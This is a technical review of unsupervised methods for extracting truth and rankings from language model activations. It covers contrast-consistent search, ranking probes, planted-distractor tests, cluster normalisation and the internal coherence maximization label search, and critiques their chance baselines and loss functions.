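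Stoehr and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts were ambiguous. "Order by size" doesn't specify whether to start with the largest or the smallest item, so the model may treat both as candidates for first place. Counting reversed lists as correct doesn't fix this, because a list that starts with the largest country and continues with the smallest is wrong in both directions. Pairwise prompts avoid the problem by asking which item is "more", so they allow a fairer comparison.

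### What random guessing scores

Stoehr and colleagues measure the share of pairs in the right order and Kendall's tau (τ), which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one.

For Russia, Canada, China and the United States, the alphabetical order matches the order by area on four of the six pairs, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The order by population matches on only two, so τ = −0.33. But the researchers reverse a ranking when that improves its score, so the order by population also scores 0.33.

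They give 50% as the baseline for the share of correct pairs. This is the lowest possible score once reversal is allowed, but random guessing does better on average. Four items have 24 possible orders. If one reverses the orders that score below zero, two have a τ of 1, six have 0.67, ten have 0.33 and six have 0. The average is

(2 × 1 + 6 × 0.67 + 10 × 0.33 + 6 × 0)/24 = 0.39

The first two score columns below repeat the calculation for longer lists. In the last column, a coin toss decides each pair separately, so the verdicts might not form a consistent order.

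| Items | τ, random order | Correct pairs, random order | Correct pairs, separate coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 69% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% | 62% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 64% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.23 | 62% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 60% | 56% |

Random orders have an average τ of zero for any number of items without reversal, but with reversal the chance level is almost twice as high for four items as for ten. Stoehr and colleagues chose τ partly because it doesn't depend on the number of items, which is true of the chance level only without reversal.

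The scoring also favours transitive methods. In a random order, one misplaced item puts several pairs wrong at once, so the share of correct pairs varies more than it does with independent random guesses, and choosing the better direction raises the score more. A probe that scores each item therefore starts about four percentage points ahead of one that judges each pair separately, even if neither has learned anything. This advantage disappears with τ, because the researchers first turn the separate judgements into a ranking by counting wins, so random guesses also produce a random order.

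### One sign for each list

These chance levels assume that the researchers choose the direction separately for each list. They write that they reverse "the predicted order" when this helps, which suggests a separate choice. The main experiment requires one, because they train a new probe on each list and the probes' signs are unrelated. If they had chosen one sign for a whole dataset, about half the lists would have come out backwards, and even perfect probes would have averaged close to zero on the larger datasets.

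It makes a large difference which choice they make when one probe ranks many lists, as the approximate chance levels for τ show.

| Dataset | Lists | Average items | Sign chosen per list | One sign per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic facts | 2 | 6.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Adjectives by intensity | 38 | 4.47 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| WikiLists | 69 | 9.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic context | 2 | 6.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
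| News entities | 362 | 7.50 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Product reviews | 805 | 5.00 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The values in the fourth column assume that all lists in a dataset are close to the average length. A wider mix of lengths would raise them slightly.

Stoehr and colleagues average their results over the datasets that test factual knowledge. If the first three datasets in the table count equally, random orders would average about 0.29, and two short lists would count as much as all of WikiLists.

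Even this baseline may be too low, because an untrained ranking probe could do better than a random order, just as untrained CCS probes did better than chance on yes-no questions. If the items differ mainly in size, a random direction will often rank them roughly from smallest to largest or from largest to smallest. Stoehr and colleagues don't describe any test of untrained probes, so it is unclear how much of their probes' accuracy comes from training.

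### Pairs against whole lists

CCS on item pairs uses only the negation constraint, while OrdRegCCR relates all the items in a list to one another. TripletCCR, which compares distances among three items, outperformed OrdRegCCR, even though Stoehr and colleagues designed OrdRegCCR to secure transitivity. If transitivity were an important source of accuracy, one might expect OrdRegCCR to do best.

The methods differ in several ways.

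| Method | Text given to the model | What the loss compares | Can it produce a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS on item pairs | Two items and an answer | "Yes" and "No" for one question | Yes |
| CCS on single items | One item | Sum of two scores | No |
| MarginCCR | One item | Distance between two scores | No |
| TripletCCR | One item | Two distances among three scores | No |
| OrdRegCCR | One item | Totals over the whole list | No |

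The last four methods always produce transitive rankings, so transitivity can't explain why TripletCCR beat OrdRegCCR. Both also start from the same activations, which leaves the loss and the way the probe turns activations into scores as possible explanations. OrdRegCCR has to fit a separate rank for every item using only two parameters for the spacing of its thresholds. If its code follows the printed formula, the loss also rewards columns with totals that are too high. OrdRegCCR's result is therefore poor evidence against listwise constraints in general.

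Only the step from the first row to the second introduces transitivity, but it also changes the text. "Is Russia more in terms of size than Canada?" names both countries, so the model can compare them itself. "The size of Canada is [MASK]" names only one, so the probe has to make the comparison using a scale that works for every country. A model might be better at one of these tasks than the other. If the probe on single items did better, the reason could be transitivity or the simpler text. If it did worse, the loss of a direct comparison could hide a benefit from transitivity.

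Stoehr and colleagues also train the probes differently, updating the pairwise probes on two items at a time and the others on a whole list. Both kinds train for 200 passes through the data, so the pairwise probes probably get more updates. The researchers kept the margin, learning rate and starting weights fixed because they had no separate data for choosing them. Tuning these improved results in early trials, and better settings might change which method performs best.

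Even the pairwise method produces a transitive ranking, because the researchers count each item's wins after training. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, and a probe gets every comparison right except that it puts D above A. The verdicts contain a cycle, since A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. A and B have three wins each, C and D have two each, and E has none. If the raw scores break both ties correctly, the final ranking is perfect even though one of the ten comparisons was wrong. Stoehr and colleagues observed this kind of error tolerance in their pairwise results.

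Transitivity can therefore help after training without being part of the loss. One could test whether it also helps during training by training two probes on the same pairwise texts with the CCS loss and adding a penalty for cycles to only one. The paper does not make this comparison.

Single-item probes take much less compute to run than pairwise probes, which is a practical reason to prefer them whether or not transitivity improves them. For ten countries, the single-item methods need ten texts, while asking about every pair in both orders, once with each answer, takes 180.

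Single-item probes also produce a scale. Stoehr and colleagues plot TripletCCR's scores to show how far apart the items are, and present this as an advantage for interpretability. The order of the items comes from the activations and the learned direction, but the distances also depend on the loss. TripletCCR's loss pushes scores at least 0.2 apart where possible and penalises even spacing, so a large gap between two countries need not mean that the model represents their sizes as very different.

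### Why the supervised ceiling is too easy to reach

Stoehr and colleagues trained probes with labels and tested them on the same list to estimate an upper limit on what a probe can extract from the activations. They expect a supervised probe to fail if the prompt is entirely random.

This expectation is wrong for a linear probe on a short list. Such a probe can normally produce any order. Because it would be trained and tested on the same labeled items, it could fit the correct order even if random numbers replaced the activations. It would fail only in special cases, such as when the prompt produces identical activations for several items.

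The supervised ceiling measures how well a loss and a training procedure fit a known order, and it can't show that the model represents that order. Stoehr and colleagues report that TripletCCR was the best unsupervised method, but the supervised triplet loss doesn't have the highest ceiling. The triplet loss therefore fell short of a perfect ranking that almost certainly existed. One likely reason is that it penalizes even spacing.

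The same flexibility affects the main results for the unsupervised probes, which are also trained and tested on the same list. Without labels, these probes can't memorise the correct order, so a high score shows that training tends to find something related to that order. But because each list has its own probe weights, the score doesn't show that the probe found a general direction for ranking.

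### Lists that the probe has not seen

In a further experiment, Stoehr and colleagues looked for a general direction using four-fold cross-validation. They split the lists in a dataset into four parts, trained one probe on three of them and tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This requires at least four lists, so the synthetic datasets, with two lists each, are too small for it on their own.

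Testing the probe on new lists is a stronger test than the main experiment because the probe can't adjust its weights to the test list. On WikiLists, a single probe could still fit any ordering of the items in each training list, so if it ranks new lists well, training must have found a direction that also works for them.

Stoehr and colleagues found that the probes carried over to new lists, particularly for the adjectives, whose lists are the most alike. If the sign is chosen separately for each list, the adjectives also have the highest chance level of the six datasets, at 0.36. That could account for part of the apparent success, but the researchers don't specify how they chose the sign in this experiment.

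Whether researchers choose the probe's sign for each list or once for the dataset also affects what a good score means. Suppose the test includes the lists "good, great, awesome" and "bad, awful, horrible", both ordered from mild to intense. A probe that tracks positive sentiment ranks "awesome" highest in the first list and "bad" highest in the second, so it orders the first list correctly by intensity and the second in reverse. If the researchers choose the sign separately for each list, both rankings are perfect and the probe appears to track intensity. If they choose one sign for the dataset, the two lists cancel out. With one probe for many lists, a single sign is the better rule because it requires the same end of the scale to mean "more" every time.

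The unsupervised probes did not fall far behind probes trained with labels, especially on datasets with few lists. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the unsupervised probes use more general ranking properties and are less likely to overfit, meaning to learn details of the training lists that don't apply elsewhere. This is plausible, but the gap could also be small because the supervised probe did badly, which is likely when it has hundreds of weights and only a few dozen training lists. The gap on large datasets is more informative because a supervised probe has enough data there to learn the intended order. The unsupervised probes lagged further behind on those datasets.

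### Is it the intended order?

Stoehr and colleagues offer the cross-validation partly as a reply to the objection that such probes find only the most salient feature. But a salient feature can also generalize to new lists, and the researchers did not add a distractor to distinguish it from the intended ranking.

Some of the synthetic lists in these experiments have features that a probe could use instead of the intended one. One list contains the numbers 1, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000, so a probe that only counts digits gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and leaves 100 and 500 tied. The text about colours names the three most popular in order, then the three least popular in reverse order, so a probe that follows the order of mention gets 12 of the 15 pairs right, for a τ of 0.6. In the list about money, the order of mention gets only 8 of 15 pairs right, so a probe would need some other feature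 to do well.

WikiLists ranks countries by several criteria, so it could support a better test without new distractors. The test would keep the same countries and change only the criterion in the prompt. A probe that follows the criterion should then rank the countries differently, while one that follows how familiar they are should rank them much the same. The paper reports no such comparison, and a good average score across all the lists can't distinguish the two kinds of probe, because many of the criteria correlate with familiarity.

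Stoehr and colleagues suggest larger models for future work, but no one seems to have published a similar unsupervised ranking probe on a large model since. The closest later work is a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, *Directional Concept Scales for Latent Space Interpretability* (2025), which covers several ways of finding scales inside models, including probes trained on logical constraints. According to its abstract, performance and interpretability can support each other when the constraint is the right inductive bias for the task, meaning that it favors the right kind of solution.

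## Tests with planted distractors and salient features

Accuracy measures how often a probe is right, but not what it has learned when it is wrong. To find out, researchers plant a distractor, a feature they control that is unrelated to truth, and check whether the probe predicts it. The tests described here all use pairs of opposite answers, so any conclusions about larger groups and rankings are inferences from those results.

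### Banana or Shed

Farquhar and colleagues planted distractors in prompts for the models T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They trained probes from 50 random starts and reported all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

In one test, each film review appeared in two prompts, one ending with the word "positive" and the other with "negative". Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to both prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both prompts for the rest. With Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews dropped to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their starting weights did not. The predictions of two simpler methods also tracked the added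 word. These were principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction in which the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ vary most, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters.

The methods didn't always pick up the distractor. When the task was to choose which of two topics fit a text, the correct choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and PCA and k-means still found the correct choice. CCS found the correct choice from some initializations and the added word from others. The distractor also had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL than with Chinchilla.

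It may seem odd that this distractor works at all. "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, and anything that shifts both activations equally cancels out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains how the word can get through. Suppose the model has a direction that represents the *combination* of the answer and the added word, with these values:

| | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" |
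|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Banana" | +1 | −1 |
| Ends in "Shed" | −1 | +1 |

Each column averages zero, so subtracting the average for each answer leaves the values unchanged. Each row contains two opposite values, so a probe along this direction satisfies the negation constraint on every pair. It outputs "positive" for Banana and "negative" for Shed. This explanation works only if the model represents such combinations along their own directions, and the paper cites evidence that models do this even for arbitrary pairs of features.

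### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a stated opinion, which is a more realistic distractor than "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave the review, added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and ended with "I think it is" and the answer. Most of the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention of her opinion was enough to cause this, and in Chinchilla it happened at every layer they tried. In T5-FLAN-XXL, it took several repetitions.

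Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get this result by checking whether the last word repeats the word after "Alice thinks it is", so the result doesn't show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The probes fail to find the sentiment under either explanation, but the simpler one makes the experiment weaker evidence that probes pick up a model's representation of someone else's knowledge instead of the model's own.

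In a third test, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion but showed her choosing between two topics for short texts. She chose correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other topics, so a probe that predicted Alice's answers would score near zero on texts about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her answers, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

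The cluster-norm paper could not reproduce this result on Mistral 7B or two other models. None of its CCS probes on Mistral scored near zero on companies, and PCA scored 100%. Yet Alice did affect the models' answers to direct questions. Accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral and from 97% to 17% for Llama 3 8B. On Mistral, then, the probes recovered the right answer when the output followed Alice, as their inventors had hoped.

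The researchers suspect that Chinchilla's larger size explains the difference, since a larger model may represent Alice's implied view more clearly. If so, such probes could be less reliable on more capable models. But the models also differ in their training, so the comparison is weak evidence about size.

### Small changes to the prompt

The choice of prompt can matter even without a distractor. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. The cluster-norm researchers found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so they ran the test on another collection of true and false claims, CommonClaim. These are their results for Mistral:

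| Prompt | CCS | PCA | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| With the instruction | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| With the instruction, addressed to a professor | 76% | 79% | 81% |

They suggest that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge the model represents. But the labeled probe does equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contain about as much linear information about truth each time. A simpler explanation is that the instruction makes truth more prominent in the activations, which matters only to a probe that has to find it without labels.

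### Normalising each cluster separately

One possible remedy is to normalise the "Banana" reviews separately. In the table for Banana and Shed, every "positive" text among these reviews has a value of +1 along the combined direction, so subtracting their average leaves zero. This removes the distractor, but truth still varies from review to review.

Cluster normalisation does this even when the distractor is unknown. It averages the two activations in each pair, clusters pairs with similar averages, and normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. Averaging is meant to keep truth from affecting the clusters, because every pair contains one true text and one false one. The researchers tested the resulting probes on data normalised in the ordinary way. Accuracy on Mistral improved in three of four comparisons and barely changed in the fourth.

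| Distractor | CCS | CCS, by cluster | PCA | PCA, by cluster | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalisation closes 59% of the gap between CCS and the labeled probe when the distractor is random words, and 72% when it is Alice's opinion. However, few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral predicted Alice's opinion. Most predicted neither her opinion nor the sentiment, so the distractor seems to have disrupted training more often than it made the probe learn her opinion. Probes on other models predicted her opinion more often, and cluster normalisation usually helped them too, though it hurt performance on Phi-2. Cluster normalisation made no difference in the prompt test, which had no distractor to remove.

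### Prominence and consistency

Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA often make the same mistakes, agreeing more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. PCA has no consistency term but still reached about 97–98% of CCS's accuracy in the original tests, so they conclude that the term contributes little.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the constraint is partly built into PCA on differences. If x and y are the values of the two texts along some direction, the squared difference is

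(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, so they act like the confidence term in CCS. The last term adds to the total when x and y have opposite signs, so it acts like the consistency term. Values of 1 and −1 give a total of 4, while two values of 1 give 0. PCA therefore rewards opposite answers. Its success shows that the particular CCS loss is unnecessary, but not that negation is irrelevant.

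Schouten and Bloem separated the two influences more cleanly by training some probes with only the confidence term and others with only the consistency term. To check their explanation that the confidence term pulls probes towards high-variance directions, they measured how closely each probe lined up with the directions in which IMDb activations vary most. The confidence-only probes had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first of these directions (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The consistency-only probes were nearly at right angles to the top few.

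The consistency term isn't enough on its own because it favors directions along which both texts have values near zero, even if those values aren't opposite. For example, the sigmoid turns values of 0.01 and 0.005 into 0.5025 and 0.5012, which add up to almost exactly 1, so the consistency term is about 0.00001 even though both values are positive. Values of 3 and −2.5 are nearly opposite, yet their consistency term is about 0.0008, which is much worse.

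Schouten and Bloem therefore propose *relative* contrast consistency, which asks whether the sum of the two values is small compared with the values themselves. One version uses the ratio

(x + y)² / (x² + y²)

with the top and bottom each added up over all pairs. The ratio is 0 for perfectly opposite values, 1 for unrelated values and 2 for identical ones. The other version uses a difference, (x + y)² − x² − y², which simplifies to 2xy and is most negative when the values are large and opposite. Finding the direction that minimises either quantity is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns a whole list of directions at right angles (or, for the ratio, uncorrelated ones), each with a score called an eigenvalue.

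Both versions match CCS on datasets where it is reliable, but PCA can fail on them. With activations from the full stop at the end of each text, PCA scored 56% on comparisons of numbers, 51% on the locations of cities and 53% on Amazon reviews. The difference version scored 93%, 99% and 93%, and CCS did about as well. Truth was PCA's fourth direction for the number comparisons and its second for the other two datasets. A feature with high enough variance can come first in PCA even if its values in the two texts, x and y, are unrelated, because x² + y² is large even though the feature gains nothing from 2xy.

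So a constraint can make a large difference when truth is not the most prominent feature. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a richer constraint might be worth having. But the features that were more prominent than truth in these three datasets weren't consistent under negation, whereas Banana, Shed and Alice's opinion are.

### Does the eigenproblem cover exclusive options?

Schouten and Bloem's extension uses four texts about each city, two of which are true, so it doesn't test exclusive options. They look for several features at once and find, besides truth and negation, a direction that separates texts by whether they name the right country.

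With four options, the same calculation can score an unrelated property better than truth. Suppose true texts have a value of 1 and false ones 0, and the options are shuffled so that each letter is correct a quarter of the time. Normalisation turns the values in each question into 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. They add up to zero, as the method requires, and the difference version gives 0 − (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) = −0.75. An unrelated property that holds for two of the four options in every question has normalised values of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These also add up to zero, but the score is −1. Lower is better, so the unrelated property scores better than truth when the gap between the two values is the same for both. The ratio version gives both a perfect 0.

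The eigenproblem therefore requires only that the values in each group have a constant total, which is a weaker rule than exactly-one. It also restores the sign ambiguity, since a direction and its reverse have the same eigenvalue. To recover the missing part of the constraint, a researcher could afterwards fix the sign by choosing the orientation in which one option stands out above the other three, and discard directions that split the options two and two.

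### Distractors that nobody planted

COPA, the task about plausible causes and effects on which CCS did little better than chance, contained an unintended distractor. The two largest eigenvalues stood out, so Schouten and Bloem looked at examples with extreme values along the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For instance, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction identified the plausible option 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs, so truth was also present, but sentiment was more prominent and just as consistent.

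In a post about their 2026 work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues describe looking for such failures in more realistic data. They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested a probe trained on easy labeled number comparisons, hoping it would carry over to harder tasks. For the probes, they used the layer where CCS had worked best without distractors.

The first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. One solution in each pair, chosen at random, is marked in one of three ways: a character agrees with it, it has added punctuation marks, or its tense is changed. Agreement hurt every method, while tense had hardly any effect. None of the marks was related to correctness, so their prominence must explain the difference.

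In two other datasets, the prompt specifies which of two features the method should find. LIAR contains political claims labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Civil Comments contains reader comments with several labels for incivility, such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. Most methods found political leaning and toxicity whether or not the prompt specified them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a related failure in a method that does not use probes, which could not learn a preference for poems that mention the sun.

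Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one would track the right feature. An ensemble of PCA directions avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Adding labels from an easy task didn't make the methods reliable either.

Their mixture of mathematics problems and political opinions created a natural equivalent of the planted distractors "Banana" and "Shed". Some of the unsupervised methods learned to distinguish the two kinds of question. This distinction doesn't indicate which answers are true, but it can be the most prominent difference in a mixed dataset.

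### When most of the answers are the same

Normalisation causes a further problem if nearly all the claims in a training set are true. Suppose a direction has a value of 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and 99% of the claims are true. The "Yes" texts then average 0.98, and subtracting this average leaves 0.02 for a true claim and −1.98 for a false one. Most pairs end up with values of 0.02 and −0.02, close to an even split, so the confidence term does little to favour the direction.

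Burns and colleagues trained only on balanced sets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* warns that unbalanced sets can make CCS fail. Canavan and colleagues found that, on the mathematics problems, several methods did as well with almost no correct solutions in the training set as with half. But on the more realistic task of telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, unsupervised methods did badly even with a balanced set, partly because of features such as answer length. They often did worse with an unbalanced set.

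The scoring method may partly explain the first result. Canavan and colleagues measure whether a probe ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, and subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the ranking. But the scoring method doesn't explain how training found a useful direction.

Multiple choice has a practical advantage here because the researcher can shuffle the options so that each letter is correct equally often, without knowing any of the answers. On the same scale, normalisation would leave 1.5 for the true option and −0.5 for each false one, so most of the variation due to truth remains. Comparing each pair of items in both orders balances ranking questions in the same way.

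### Predictions for larger groups

The results described so far don't show how a distractor affects an exactly-one probe, but we can infer which distractors the constraint permits from the mathematics and the experiments on pairs.

An opinion that names one option, such as "Alice thinks it is B", satisfies the exactly-one constraint, so it should mislead the probe as much as it does in pairs. If Alice picks each letter equally often, normalisation gives her answers the same values as the truth, 0.75 for the chosen option and −0.25 for each of the other three, and the probe should find whichever feature is more prominent. If Alice chooses at random, a probe that tracks her answers will be right 25% of the time.

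"Banana" and "Shed" should have a harder time, since the probe has to turn a feature with two values into a choice among four options. Let aₖ be the amount by which "Banana" raises the probe's total at letter k, let "Shed" lower it by the same amount, and let b be the bias. Letter k counts as true when b + aₖ > 0 for Banana questions, and when b − aₖ > 0 for Shed questions. Each kind of question needs exactly one winner. With three or more options, this is possible only if b is negative, one letter has aₖ above −b, a different letter has aₖ below b, and the rest lie in between. Here is an example with b = −1:

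| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of "Banana", aₖ | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for Banana questions | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Total for Shed questions | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The probe has to read the word with opposite signs at two letters and more or less ignore it at the others. In a pair, it needs only the opposite signs. If the effect were +2, +2, −2 and −2, the probe could at best split its answer between two options, which has a semantic loss of 0.69. The constraint therefore excludes some combinations that negation allows, but it may not exclude all of them, because a linear probe could build the required pattern if the model represents the word's effect at each letter separately.

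The exactly-one constraint should also help against a character who is known only for being wrong. Avoiding "company" leaves one answer when there are two topics, but avoiding the right answer among four options leaves three. A probe that gives those three the same probability has a semantic loss of at least 0.81. The constraint would not help if the prompt made it clear which wrong answer Alice would give.

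The exactly-one constraint rules out some probes that track length or sentiment, but not others. Suppose the options in one question have 40, 12, 11 and 9 words, and those in another have 8, 3, 3 and 2. No single cutoff picks out the longest option in both, so a linear probe that reads the number of words would violate the constraint, while one that reads a direction for "longest of the four" would satisfy it. Whether length misleads the probe therefore depends on whether the model compares the options with one another, which seems likely when all four appear in the prompt.

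In rankings, the trivial distractor is harmless to probes that score items individually. If every text about a list ends in "Banana", the word can't put one item above another, and normalising each list removes the word's average effect. But any scale satisfies the ranking constraint, so a complete ranking that Alice states in the prompt would satisfy it perfectly.

| Distractor | Yes-no pair | Four options | Scores for single items |
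|---|---|---|---|
| Same random word throughout a question or list | Allowed | Allowed only with opposite signs at two letters | No effect on the order |
| Alice states her answer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if she ranks every item |
| Alice avoids the right answer | Allowed | Excluded if the wrong options look alike | Allowed if she reverses the order |
| Length or sentiment | Often allowed | Allowed if the same cutoff always isolates one option | Allowed |

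Pairwise ranking probes are a special case because a penalty for cycles in the loss would work against a distractor such as a random word at the end of each question. If that word determined every verdict, the verdicts would usually contain cycles.

Cluster normalisation should also work with four options, at least when the distractor is a stated opinion. Alice's choice of letter is the same in all four texts of a question, so it survives averaging, and the clustering could group all the questions where she says "B". Within that cluster, the B text always agrees with her and the others never do, so normalising each letter removes the feature. But the correct letter is also the same across a question's four texts. If the model already represents "the answer is B" while processing each of them, the clustering might group questions by their correct answers, and normalisation would then remove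 the truth as well. The same risk exists for pairs, and the cluster-norm paper acknowledges that its method depends on the averages containing no information about truth.

### Varying only the constraint

To measure what a richer constraint adds, an experiment has to keep the questions, model and distractor the same and change only the loss. None of the distractor studies above does this. Such an experiment could use four-option questions, each with an opinion from Alice that names a random option. For each option, the model would process one text that calls it correct and one that calls it incorrect, or eight texts per question.

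Three probes could then train on the same normalised activations, with the same confidence term and the same random starts:

- one with only the negation constraint, applied to each of the four pairs;
- one that also requires a quarter of all the options in the dataset to be correct;
- one that instead requires exactly one correct option in each question.

The second probe is included because the exactly-one constraint also gives information about how many options are true overall. Comparing the second and third probes would show whether linking the options has an effect beyond this information. The researcher would report how often each probe chooses the correct option and how often it chooses Alice's for each random start, since an average could hide the split that Farquhar and colleagues saw. Untrained and labeled probes would provide the lower and upper limits.

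Repeating Alice's opinion would make the test more sensitive. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of repetitions from zero to seven and found that models differ in how many it takes to mislead a probe. If the exactly-one constraint protects against stated opinions, its probe should take more repetitions to mislead than the other two. The mathematics predicts such a difference for Banana and Shed but not for Alice, so running both distractors would test the reasoning as well as the probes.

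## Searching for consistent labels instead of training a probe

A probe's loss penalizes contradictions, but training can still leave some in place if that makes the outputs more confident. A probe can also only give answers that fit its form, which is usually a single direction in the activations. Searching for labels directly avoids both limits. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) does this with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that break no logical rule and that a language model can predict from one another. ICM uses the output probabilities of a base model, which is trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant, and doesn't use activations.

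### Why predictability needs a rule

Each example is a claim to label True or False, such as "The answer to 27 + 15 is 42". To score a set of labels, ICM shows the model all the labeled claims except one and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the remaining claim's label. Repeating this for every claim and adding up the results gives the *mutual predictability* P(D) of the labeled dataset D. The full score is

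U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the contradictions between labels. The sum runs over every ordered pair of claims, so each contradictory pair counts twice. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

Mutual predictability is high when the labels follow one concept that the model recognises, but it is also high when every label is the same. Suppose 100 claims state both sides of 50 comparisons ("A is better than B" and "B is better than A"), and that, given m True labels and no False ones, the model assigns True a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2) for the next claim. If every label is True, each one has a probability of 100/101 given the other 99, and P(D) is about −1.0. If the model predicts each correct label with a probability of 0.9, P(D) is −10.5 for the correct labels.

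With α = 50, these become −50 and −527. The all-True labeling contradicts itself on all 50 comparisons, which lowers its score by 100 points to −150, still much better than −527. With these numbers, the penalty is far too small to rule out that labeling. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and they added a step that repairs them.

Measuring predictability differently wouldn't solve this. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats mutual predictability as an approximation to the joint probability of the labels that takes less compute. The joint probability is calculated by predicting each label only from those before it. In the example, the joint log-probability of the all-True labeling is −log 101 ≈ −4.6, which is still better than −10.5.

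### The search and the repair step

Trying every labeling is impossible for more than a few dozen claims, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts by labeling a few claims at random, typically eight. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabeled claims that share a rule with labeled ones are about 100 times more likely to come up.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
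3. Repair any contradictions this causes.
4. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher. If the score is lower by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).

T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls during the search, as in simulated annealing, a standard search method that accepts some bad moves early to avoid getting stuck. A new label usually lowers the score because it adds a negative term to P(D). If nothing else changes, a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points, and ICM accepts it with a probability of 59% at the start and 5% after 100 steps. A label with a probability of 0.5 lowers the score by 34.7 points and has only a 3% chance of being accepted even at the start. The search therefore tends to label easy claims first.

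To repair a contradiction, ICM takes the two claims involved, lists the pairs of labels that the rule allows, and chooses the pair with the highest score. For example, consider three proposed answers to 27 + 15. The probabilities here are invented, and for simplicity, changing one label doesn't affect any other probability. Early in the search, the model gives "32" a 60% chance of being right, so ICM labels it True. The model then gives "42" an 80% chance, so ICM labels that True as well. Two different answers can't both be right, so ICM compares the allowed pairs of labels.

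| "42" | "32" | 50 × log-probability | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | −36.7 | −2 | −38.7 |
| True | False | −57.0 | 0 | −57.0 |
| False | True | −106.0 | 0 | −106.0 |
| False | False | −126.3 | 0 | −126.3 |

The best consistent pair labels "42" True and "32" False, so the repair corrects the earlier mistake instead of rejecting the new label. The model assigns the third answer, "41", a 30% chance. ICM labels it False, which is consistent with the other two labels.

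Wen and colleagues describe the repair this way in words, but their pseudocode accepts it only if it raises the score. In the table, the repair lowers the score from −38.7 to −57.0, so the contradiction would stay. Under these assumptions, the pseudocode would change "32" to False only if the model gave it less than a 51% chance of being right. Unless the software differs from the pseudocode, ICM doesn't strictly enforce its constraints.

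### Which labels contradict each other

The rules depend on the dataset. GSM8K has several solutions to each mathematics problem, Alpaca has pairs of assistant responses to the same request, and TruthfulQA has several answers to each question. A fourth dataset pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task is to tell which is which. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) describes the rules in more detail than the original paper.

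| Dataset | Linked claims | Both True? | Both False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solutions with different final answers | No | Yes |
| GSM8K | Solutions with the same final answer | Yes | Yes |
| Alpaca and blog posts | "A beats B" and "B beats A" | No | See below |
| TruthfulQA | Answers that are both right or both wrong | Yes | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | One right answer and one wrong answer | No | No |

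Two solutions with the same final answer must get the same label. This can conflict with the correct labels, because Wen and colleagues also had a model check the intermediate steps and counted a solution as wrong if it reached the right number by faulty reasoning.

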